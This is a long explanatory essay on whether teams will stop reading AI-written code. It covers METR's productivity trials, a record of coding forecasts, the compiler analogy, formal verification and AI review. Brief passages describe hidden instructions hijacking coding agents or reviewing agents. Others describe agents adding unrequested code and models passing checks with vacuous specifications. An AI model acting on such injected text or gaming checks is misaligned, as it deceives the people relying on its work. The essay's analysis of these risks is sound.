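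The trend could also speed up if AI does more of AI development. METR estimated how much this had already happened in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speedup was probably due more to AI than to anything else, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

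Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling time measured in November 2026 already includes some of the speed-up, so the report doesn't justify halving the waiting times above, which would shorten only with further acceleration.

### What forecasters predict

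The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates in response to METR's report. The group uses "automated coder" for an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. It uses "superhuman AI researcher" for a later stage, when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Research at an AI company includes a lot of programming, so this forecast implies that coding at such companies would be automated by then too.

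Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup for November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, while extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7 speedup gave February 2027.

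The methods agree fairly well, but several of them depend on the same report, so if METR's estimate is too high, those methods will all be wrong. Ord is much more cautious. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), four months before the report came out, he thought that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an explosion in ability, and that AI able to match people in general could easily be more than a decade away.

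Forecasts like these predict different things, and only some of them bear on whether people will read code.

| Forecast | Prediction | What kind of prediction it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Ability, with half of attempts failing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Ability, as a company goal |
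| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Ability to do without human researchers |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | Ability |
| *Surfing the Vibe Continuum*, 2026 | Nobody writing code by hand within a year | Adoption, with people still reviewing |

None of the measured trends predicts that people will stop checking agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the company's planned automated researcher as working "under human supervision". By then, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, also under human direction. A company may keep checking an agent's work long after the agent is able to do the job, or may stop too early because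 it is under pressure.

Lifland and colleagues expect the ability soonest and are among the least willing to see it used without oversight. They want companies to pause or slow down because they think developers are not on track to make a superhuman researcher pursue the goals people give it. A longer time horizon wouldn't resolve that worry, because METR's tasks measure whether an agent can produce a result that passes the tests. An agent that always passed might still add code that nobody asked for and the tests don't check for.

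## How have earlier predictions about coding agents turned out?

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues can't be checked until 2027, but several older predictions about coding agents already can be. Optimists often expected change too soon, especially in how quickly most programmers would hand their work to AI. Sceptics usually described the agents of their day fairly but expected the agents' faults to last much longer than they did. Nearly all of these predictions are about who or what writes the code, so they could come true even if people still read every line.

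The table lists the main ones, including two by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

| Who and when | Prediction | What would settle it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | AI's share of new code in September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | AI's share of new code in March 2026 | Wrong for the industry, nearly right for some experts |
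| 88 economists and AI experts, 2025 | AI shortens developers' tasks by almost 40% | METR's trial | Wrong: tasks took 19% longer |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee or intern are about a decade away | Such agents arriving long before 2035 | Open |
| Unnamed sceptics, January 2026 | AI can't build large, serious software | One counterexample in wide use | Wrong |
| Willison, January 2026 | Someone builds a full web browser mainly with AI by 2029 | A complete browser | Open, though a basic renderer exists |
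| Willison, April 2026 | AI "could" write 95% of the code of half of all engineers by the end of 2026 | A worldwide survey | Unmeasured |
| Willison, September 2026 | Designing a fun game remains a human skill | An AI-designed game that he finds fun | Wrong within a month |

### Who writes the code

Amodei made his predictions at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. But he said programmers would still have to specify the program, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure, so the predictions would not have described vibe coding even if both had come true on time.

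He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs across the economy, which suggests he meant everyone's. If so, he was far off. Just after the six months ended, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, citing surveys in which AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for exact figures, but the prediction would have been wrong even if the true shares were twice as high.

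Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction, saying that 90% was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Seven months after the prediction, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even that. Such claims are hard to judge partly because a share of code can mean many things. A line that a programmer finishes by accepting a suggestion may count the same as one that an agent wrote unsupervised.

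The second deadline was March 2026. A month earlier, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4%. That figure excludes every other AI tool, so AI's total share was higher, but nobody has shown that it was near 100%. Some experts had nearly reached 100% in their own work by then. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) wrote in January that he and many expert programmers he knew now typed less than a tenth of their code by hand.

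Willison's own prediction was presented as more certain when it was repeated. In April 2026 the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky asked him when half the world's engineers would have AI write all their code. In the transcript from Lenny's Newsletter, Willison lowered "all" to 95% and replied that "it could happen by the end of this year". He expected only that by then it would "not be uncommon" for an engineer to say that AI wrote almost all of their code. *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026), by Willison, reprints the chapter titles that Rachitsky's team gave the video. One of them drops the "could" and presents the 50% figure as his prediction.

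The mild version of Willison's prediction has come true, but given what he had written in January, it was already close to true when he made it. Nobody has measured the strong version. Willison also named obstacles that better models won't remove, such as the practice it takes to use agents well and the greater scepticism he sees among European programmers.

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in February in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. With under four weeks of the year left, the title is still in common use.

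### Karpathy's decade and the toy-project claim

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Karpathy in October 2025 why he called this the decade of agents when others called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy answered that an agent should be like an employee or intern you might hire. He said current agents "just don't work" by that standard because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about ten years, an estimate he based on intuition and 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

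He was also thinking of his recent experience with nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code he had just written for building a small ChatGPT clone. He had found agents "not net useful" for it. The models kept trying to replace his own routine for synchronizing eight graphics processors with the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions. He said agents were good at boilerplate but bad at "code that has never been written before", and he mostly used autocomplete.

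Four months later, Karpathy had reversed that judgement. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In a later interview described in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent.

Whether Karpathy's October prediction failed depends on which version people judge. In the headline of *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, Coacci (2025) reported it as agents needing a decade "before they even work". If that includes coding agents, it was wrong within two months, by Karpathy's own account. But he had been talking about something closer to a colleague, and he already used Claude and Codex every day. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, noticed at the time that Karpathy was using a different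 definition.

The prediction is still open on Karpathy's definition, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI believes it already has an automated research intern, which would satisfy the "intern" part of "employee or intern" in under a year. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the standard for its employees on any task, which suggests that the "employee" part is still some way off.

A more common sceptical claim was that LLMs could manage toy projects but not "anything large and serious". Willison reported it in January 2026 without naming anyone, so this is an opponent's summary of the sceptics' view. He predicted that it would be proved wrong within three years, and it was in about eight months. In August, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Paul Dix on Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. AI had written a million lines of code to move Bun to another programming language, then refined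 them over a couple of months, and the result was running on millions of developers' machines.

Dix anticipated the objection that the agents could compare their work with the old version at every step, and thought it understated the achievement. Even with that advantage, the agents' work on Bun contradicts the claim that AI is only good for toy projects. But because the old version served as a nearly complete specification, the work isn't evidence against the narrower conjecture of Michels and colleagues about mature codebases.

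Willison's browser prediction has a similar limit. He chose a browser partly because large public test suites for browsers already exist. Within weeks the company Cursor had set agents to build one, and Willison wrote that he "may have been off by three years". Then one engineer with one agent produced what Willison called a "very solid basic renderer" in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. A renderer draws web pages and is only part of a browser, so the prediction has not yet come true, but he had clearly expected slower progress.

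A third sceptical forecast, that growth in agents' time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, has another year to run.

### The 19% slowdown

The most careful test of a prediction went against the optimists. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

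In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate forecasts of the result. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

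The slowdown probably had causes particular to this setting. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the projects required. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Even if they had skipped that work, their tasks would still have taken roughly 8% longer than without AI. Vibe coding in early 2025 would therefore probably not have made these developers faster on these projects.

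Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and thought a significant speedup in the same setting might come soon. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

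METR considers those numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, at least for the $50 an hour that METR now paid, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their time hard to record. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It is changing the study's design.

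METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and published their answers in May. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast in early 2026, and median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's trial had measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, but its results are good reason to discount such answers. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

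Writers kept citing the 19% slowdown after newer models had replaced the ones tested. *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), a blog post from April, said developers were "Still 19% Slower With AI", as if the second trial had confirmed the first. It also described the comparison as one between developers with AI and similar developers without it, but the same people had done both kinds of task. That month, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrected the opposite mistake of citing the second trial as proof of an 18% gain. Dubach (2026) listed the 19% figure first among the main points of a March article, but further down limited it to one early-2025 setting.

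*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) complains that people who liked the slowdown result used it to mock AI hype and people who disliked it attacked the method, while almost nobody noticed the paper's own prediction that it would go out of date. Corrections also reach fewer people. The blogger who wrote *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* remembered the original result being "all over the place" but came across METR's February update only much later.

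People also still cite the figure because no equally rigorous measurement has replaced it. As agents improve, it gets harder to find programmers who will work without them for comparison, so the most rigorous measurement is also one of the oldest. Citations should mention that it was made with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may stay relevant longer, because it is about people rather than particular models.

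### Three jumps in a year

Many programmers say coding agents changed in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison recalls that he had to correct Claude Code too often for it to save him much time, but that with Opus 4.5 it got most of his everyday problems right. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes in *November Inflection* (2026), last wrote code by hand late that year, after almost four decades of programming. Max Woolf, a sceptic, hoped to make the new models fail by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept succeeding.

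The jump barely showed up in benchmark scores. OpenAI reported 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified for its best coding model that November, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from before the jump, had scored 77.2%. One explanation is that an agent is worth using only once it saves more time than people lose to its mistakes. A small improvement can make it worth using for many people at once, so gradual progress in the models can change habits abruptly. Fowler points out that the holidays also helped, because busy people had two weeks to try the new models.

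These accounts are self-reports, which were misleading in METR's trial. But an error of 40 percentage points is too small to explain reports of an agent finishing months of work in a fraction of the time.

The second jump Willison describes came with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. He calls a model "Fable class" if it can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the necessary tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a small server to collect error messages. He puts Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same class.

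The third jump, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and game design. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game that played badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had built a better one that became dull after 90 seconds. On 25 September, he reassured a conference audience that only people could still design a fun game. By 20 October, he had told Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun", and he judged that it had succeeded after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing. Anthropic had released that model on 22 September, so his claim was probably already out of date when he made it.

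He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth jump. He finds that it can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe, which is a much stronger claim than Epoch AI's November results support.

### How much to trust the next forecast

Predictions about what the best agents could do have tended to come true early or only a little late, while predictions about what the whole industry would do have taken longer than forecast. So a forecast that one leading company will soon merge most of its code without anyone reading it deserves more confidence than the same forecast about programmers in general.

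Short deadlines deserve less confidence than either. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that the technology as a whole had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of that size is small for a long-range forecast, but it is several times the three to six months he had allowed for the 90%. Willison, who follows coding agents closely, wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that "With hindsight I did very badly" on his January 2025 predictions. By September 2026 he thought his newer predictions had not been ambitious enough.

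The record also provides less independent evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because the release of the November 2025 models decided several of them. Karpathy's change of mind and the sudden drop in experts' handwritten code both followed that release. If the models had arrived a year later, the sceptics would have looked right for most of 2026. Counting each failed sceptical claim separately would therefore overstate the evidence that the next one will fail.

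The sceptics' failed claims were also unusually easy to refute. One project such as Bun disproves the claim that AI can't build serious software. Whether a team can safely stop reading its agents' code depends on how rarely serious faults occur, which no single success can show.

Failed warnings about rare disasters are even weaker evidence. In January 2026, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. In the worst version, hidden instructions would hijack people's agents and spread from one software package to the next. He admitted that he had predicted such an attack every six months and had been wrong each time. In September, he reported in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* that it still hadn't really happened. But if the chance of such an attack were 10% in every half-year, there would still be about a 66% chance of two years without one.

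## Will generated code come to be trusted the way compiled code is?

People who expect unread code to become normal often point out that programmers have already stopped reading machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A compiler produces it from the source code that people write. Programmers distrusted early compilers, which often produced bad machine code. Das (2025) finds that a first reaction against AI coding could apply almost point by point to those compilers. But compilers improved. In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar writes that skill in assembly language, a readable form of machine code, became irrelevant once compilers could produce fast code. On this view, an agent is another compiler, which translates English into source code, and people will stop reading its output once it is reliable enough.

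Programmers have heard similar promises before. *Let's talk about LLMs* cites a remark by David Parnas, quoted by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. If Parnas was right, prompting could also come to seem like ordinary programming.

### Schluntz's forecast

In a 2025 talk, *Vibe coding in prod*, the Anthropic researcher Erik Schluntz used the comparison to argue that programmers will have to stop reading every line of code. ("Prod" is the live system that customers use.) He said AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. People can read an hour's worth of code, but they can't keep up with an agent that produces a week's worth at a time. Task lengths have since grown faster than he assumed. At his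 rate they would have reached about six hours by November 2026, but METR reported about a working week that month.

Schluntz wants programmers to learn from managers, who have always had to check work they couldn't do themselves. A chief technology officer can write acceptance tests for a specialist's work without understanding how it was done, and a chief executive can spot-check the figures they understand in an accountant's model.

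He made one exception, for technical debt, which nobody could measure without reading the code. He therefore advised people to start with "leaf nodes", the parts of a program that nothing else depends on, because untidy code there doesn't make the rest of the program harder to change. He expected people to trust agents with deeper parts as models improved. A year later, the Claude Code team made a similar distinction between its product's outer layers and its core.

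Schluntz's example was a change of 22,000 lines, mostly written by Claude, to code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. At 300 lines an hour, reading it all would have taken 73 hours. Instead, the team spent days on the requirements and read only the parts that later work would build on. The team also ran long stress tests and made the system's inputs and outputs easy for people to check. Schluntz said the team ended up as confident in this change as in any other, but he gave no count of later faults. He wasn't worried about security because the system ran entirely offline, a protection that a web application handling logins doesn't have.

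He said people with no technical background shouldn't build a business with this method, because they don't know which questions to ask. He also predicted that within "a year or two", or by mid-2027 at the latest, programmers who insisted on reading every line would be at a huge disadvantage. He didn't explain how to measure that disadvantage.

Programmers stopped reading machine code because there was too much of it and it was nearly always right. As AI agents take on longer tasks, they also produce too much source code to read, but longer tasks don't mean that the code is nearly always right.

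### How agents differ from compilers

A programming language's rules define what a program means, so a compiler's output is either a faithful translation or a mistake. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, contrasts this with asking an LLM to "add error handling to this function". The LLM might catch exceptions, check the input, return error codes or log the errors, and each is a fair reading of the request.

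Alperen Keles, who posts as alpaylan, argued in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers* that the gaps in a prompt matter more than randomness or hallucination, because many programs can satisfy the same prompt and the LLM has to pick one. Someone replied that people can trust a compiler unchecked because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Keles has the stronger case, because a deterministic compiler could still make the same mistake every time, and a compiler that chose at random between two correct translations would be safe.

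Repeatability still matters in practice. Trail of Bits notes that even with an LLM's randomness set to zero, an update to the model can change the result. A team can delete its machine code and compile the same program again from source, but if it kept only its prompts, it might get a different program when it regenerates the source.

Better models can narrow the gap by guessing more accurately what the user wants. If a request leaves five independent choices open and the agent matches the user's preference on each one 95% of the time, it gets all five right 77% of the time. At 99% per choice, that rises to 95%. But some preferences aren't in the request, the codebase or any earlier conversation, and sometimes the user hasn't formed one yet. The agent can ask, but by answering, the user does part of the work of writing a specification.

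Models will probably also make fewer plain mistakes, and compilers have always made some too. In *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, Tomassetti remembers when programmers with a puzzling bug wondered whether the compiler was to blame. It usually wasn't, but one Microsoft compiler did mishandle variables declared in loops.

Eline thinks the real difference between compilers and LLMs is in what people can do after a bug report. Engineers can find the fault in a compiler's source code, fix it and add a test to keep it from coming back. Nobody can find which of an LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, caused a mistake. A better model will make fewer mistakes but will be no easier to repair. Teams can partly compensate by adding past faults to the test set for their AI reviewer, as the Claude Code team does. Millions of programs also pass through the same compiler,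 so somebody else has usually run into a fault first, whereas a program that an agent has just written has no earlier users.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that human programmers also interpret vague requests, and companies trust them. That is a good answer to anyone who rejects agents only because they are unpredictable, and it makes Schluntz's managers a better comparison than compilers. But when a manager hasn't read the code, somebody else usually has, as with the image-resizing team that Willison relied on. Companies' trust in people therefore doesn't justify trusting code that nobody reads.

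Some of an agent's work resembles compiling, such as moving Bun to another programming language with the old version as a guide. *lf-lean*, from the software verification company Theorem, describes an even closer case, in which AI models translated formal statements in a textbook from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. Software derived the requirements for a correct translation from each original, and the models produced translations with proofs for 97% of the 1,276 statements.

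### Proof in place of trust

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every input the specification allows. Verification has three parts:

1. The specification defines, in a formal language, what the program must do.
2. The proof shows step by step that the program does it.
3. The checker, a small program, goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them doesn't follow.

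In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. He argued that an LLM can safely write proofs even if it hallucinates, because the checker will reject a bad proof and the agent must try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof that has passed the checker to handcrafted code.

Verified software has a good record. Eline points out that a tool called CSmith found many bugs in the optimizers of C compilers but none in the verified optimizer of CompCert, a compiler that its developers had proved correct. But verification used to be very slow. Experts took years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system, though it has only about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

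In early 2026, AI was still bad at proving that its code was correct. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compared successive models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, on the same 20 programming tasks. The models passed tests at least 75 percentage points more often than they produced valid proofs.

That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover 239 of the test programs that feed input to the libraries. They show that each compiled program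 exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code).

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. The project took a few weeks. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq's checker verified them. No amount of fuzzing could test every possible input under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

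The guarantee assumes a RISC-V processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves. It covers only the 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. Not every attempt succeeded, and Anthropic also published specifications for targets that it couldn't prove. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the repaired version. A program can also exit normally and still produce the wrong output, as an image library would if it turned every photograph upside down.

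Because the proofs are about the compiled program, they hold even if the compiler has bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar proof eight days later for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V. Leip believes it is the first to be published.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose a team asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. The agent could write a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is short and valid, and the checker accepts it. The table shows what the team must add to the specification to rule out every wrong answer.

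| What the output must satisfy | A program that meets the specification | Its output for [3, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Returns an empty list | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Repeats the wrong number | [1, 3, 3] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | Sorts correctly | [1, 1, 3] |

Even the last specification allows a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so the program could run for decades.

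Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) describe such a fault in *Verified but Vacuous*, from an early version of their own system for producing verified code. The checker required only that the result be zero or more, and the code returned 0. They also reproduced another research group's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on the short problems in HumanEval. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on what the result should be. The example in the system's prompt didn't have one either, so this result is a reason for caution about the word "verified" more than about the model.

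In the finished version of their own system, every accepted program had a proof tied to a specification that AI had also written. Even so, 11.5% of the accepted programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Both rates are far above the 0.75% limit in the earlier $20,000 example, so these proofs alone would be a poor reason to merge the code unread.

People can miss such gaps too. *Who Watches the Watchers* quotes one of the main theorems of a verified compression library: compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. Functions that left the data unchanged, and so compressed nothing, could also satisfy that condition. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a malicious file that the compressor never produced.

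A proof can also be about the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that when an LLM rewrites code in a proof language, the proof applies to the rewritten version. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned more or less the model from the appendix of a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier LLMs, the formal models scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

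Testing the copy against the original reduces this risk. For *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 write Lean copies of functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had also passed a check by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Finding those bugs was useful even though the tests can't guarantee that every copy is exact.

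In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles asks people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proven properties instead. He agrees that proofs about the compiled program leave less to trust, but says the models of the processor and of Linux still need checking. He also doubts that proof can cover everything people want from software. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and says there is no formula for the seat.

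### Reading specifications instead of code

If the specification is what matters, people could review the specification and leave the code to machines. Mike Loukides's *Beyond Code Review*, published by O'Reilly, recommends this and compares generated code to compiler output, which for decades only a few specialists have needed to inspect. Two years earlier, in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (2024), Loukides had told readers not to get their hopes up about models that produce machine code directly.

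Loukides proposes that people decide what the software should do and judge whether it does it, while AI handles most of the work in between. The specification would cover qualities such as scalability, which people can rarely judge from the code. The team would revise it whenever a bug, a user or a failed test showed that it was wrong. Loukides acknowledges that this sounds like "waterfall" development, in which a team writes one long specification at the start and builds exactly that, but says the continual revision makes it different. He says this approach can "probably" replace code review.

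Aviator, a company that sells tools for software teams, describes a trial in *I said code review was dead. Here's what I got wrong*. A team spent two days writing and reviewing a detailed specification for one feature, then had AI write all the code. At $100 an hour, two days of one engineer's time cost $1,600, about as much as reading 21 changes at $75 each. Some of that time replaced design work the team would have had to do anyway. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that skipping the specification only postpones the work, because people who start from a rough prompt have to make rounds of corrections later.

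The Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet mocked Loukides's article on social media, and others joined in. Lars Marowsky-Brée wrote that he would accept the idea once AI could turn natural language into machine code reliably, deterministically and completely. Better models may make the translation reliable, but it can't be complete if the natural-language specification has gaps. Another critic saw review as the point where the author and the reviewer agree on what the software is for. The author presents what was asked for, and the reviewer says, "That's not what we need." A team could have that conversation about a specification, but people notice some misunderstandings only when they see the finished result.

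Specifications also change more often than the comparison with mathematics suggests. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a mathematician who repairs a broken proof leaves the theorem as it was, while many changes to ordinary software alter what the software is supposed to do. A team that reviews specifications instead of code would therefore still have to review something for most new features. Reviewing specifications saves time only when they are shorter or clearer than the code. One sentence is enough to specify sorting, but a complete specification for a tax form with hundreds of exceptions could be nearly as long as the program.

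The October project avoided this problem because one short requirement, that the program exit normally, applied to all 239 test programs. Theorem's translations avoided it because the originals supplied the requirements. So proof is likely to spread first to properties that many programs share. Schluntz suggested a way to use this when an audience member asked how people who can't program could build software safely. He hoped companies would offer ready-made systems with provably correct logins and payments, so that customers could vibe code the interface without their mistakes doing serious harm.

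## Can AI reviewers and tests replace human readers?

Most program changes have no formal specification, so a team that stops reading them has to rely on tests and AI reviewers instead of proofs. Monperrus thinks these are already good enough. In June 2026 he argued that agents had improved to the point where teams no longer needed a person to read routine changes.

### The case for ending mandatory review

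Monperrus first argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at a lower cost. A person usually sees only the diff, while an agent can work from the whole file, the tests and the history of every function the change touches. Agents would spread knowledge through a team by writing explanations on request. He admits that teams could then lose the informal conversations in which colleagues pass on what nobody has written down.

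Most organizations start by having an agent write the code and requiring a person to approve it. His second claim is that this is a dead end, partly because of the volume of code. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. At Anthropic, code output per engineer tripled in the year to March 2026. If review time grew in proportion, it would take up 30 to 45% of developers' hours, which is a lot of time but possible. If output rose tenfold, review would take 100 to 150% of their hours, so people would have to skim or skip most changes.

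Some teams already merge code without any review. Osmani cites Faros AI data showing that such merges rose 31.3% as teams went from light to heavy use of AI. He notes that reviewers fell behind, even on teams with disciplined habits, and that nobody decided to stop reviewing.

Monperrus's other reason is that people who do review agents' code tend to approve it without real scrutiny. Many of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample agree, and say polished, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less suspicious. Monperrus would instead have an independent agent review the code. A person would step in only when the agents reported uncertainty, or for the high-risk, novel and regulated changes he exempts.

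The volume argument shows that reading every change takes too much time, but not that reading is useless. A team can also respond by making changes smaller or by reading only the risky ones, and Monperrus's exceptions amount to the second option. His proposal therefore depends on a person or a tool recognizing which changes are risky. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken the service's login system. An AI reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it. This supports Monperrus's view of human reviewers, but a rule that sorted changes by size would also have missed the risk.

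Monperrus ran no experiment, and his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He points out that agents solve more than 80% of the problems on SWE-bench, but that benchmark measures how well they write fixes, not how well they spot faults in other code. His main sources on AI review date from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. Today's AI reviewers are much better, so the old studies may understate his case, but they can't establish it. He himself writes that without a benchmark comparing agents with human reviewers, claims on either side rest on "proxy evidence".

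He also responds to five objections. An AI reviewer may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, so he would have several agents review each change and require them to agree. A reviewer from the same model family as the author may overlook the same security holes, so he would use specialized models for security. He thinks architectural and ethical questions belong in design documents and product decisions, because reviewers of single changes rarely raise them. He has no full answer to the remaining objection, that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, which would not work on a human reader.

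### How many faults AI reviewers miss

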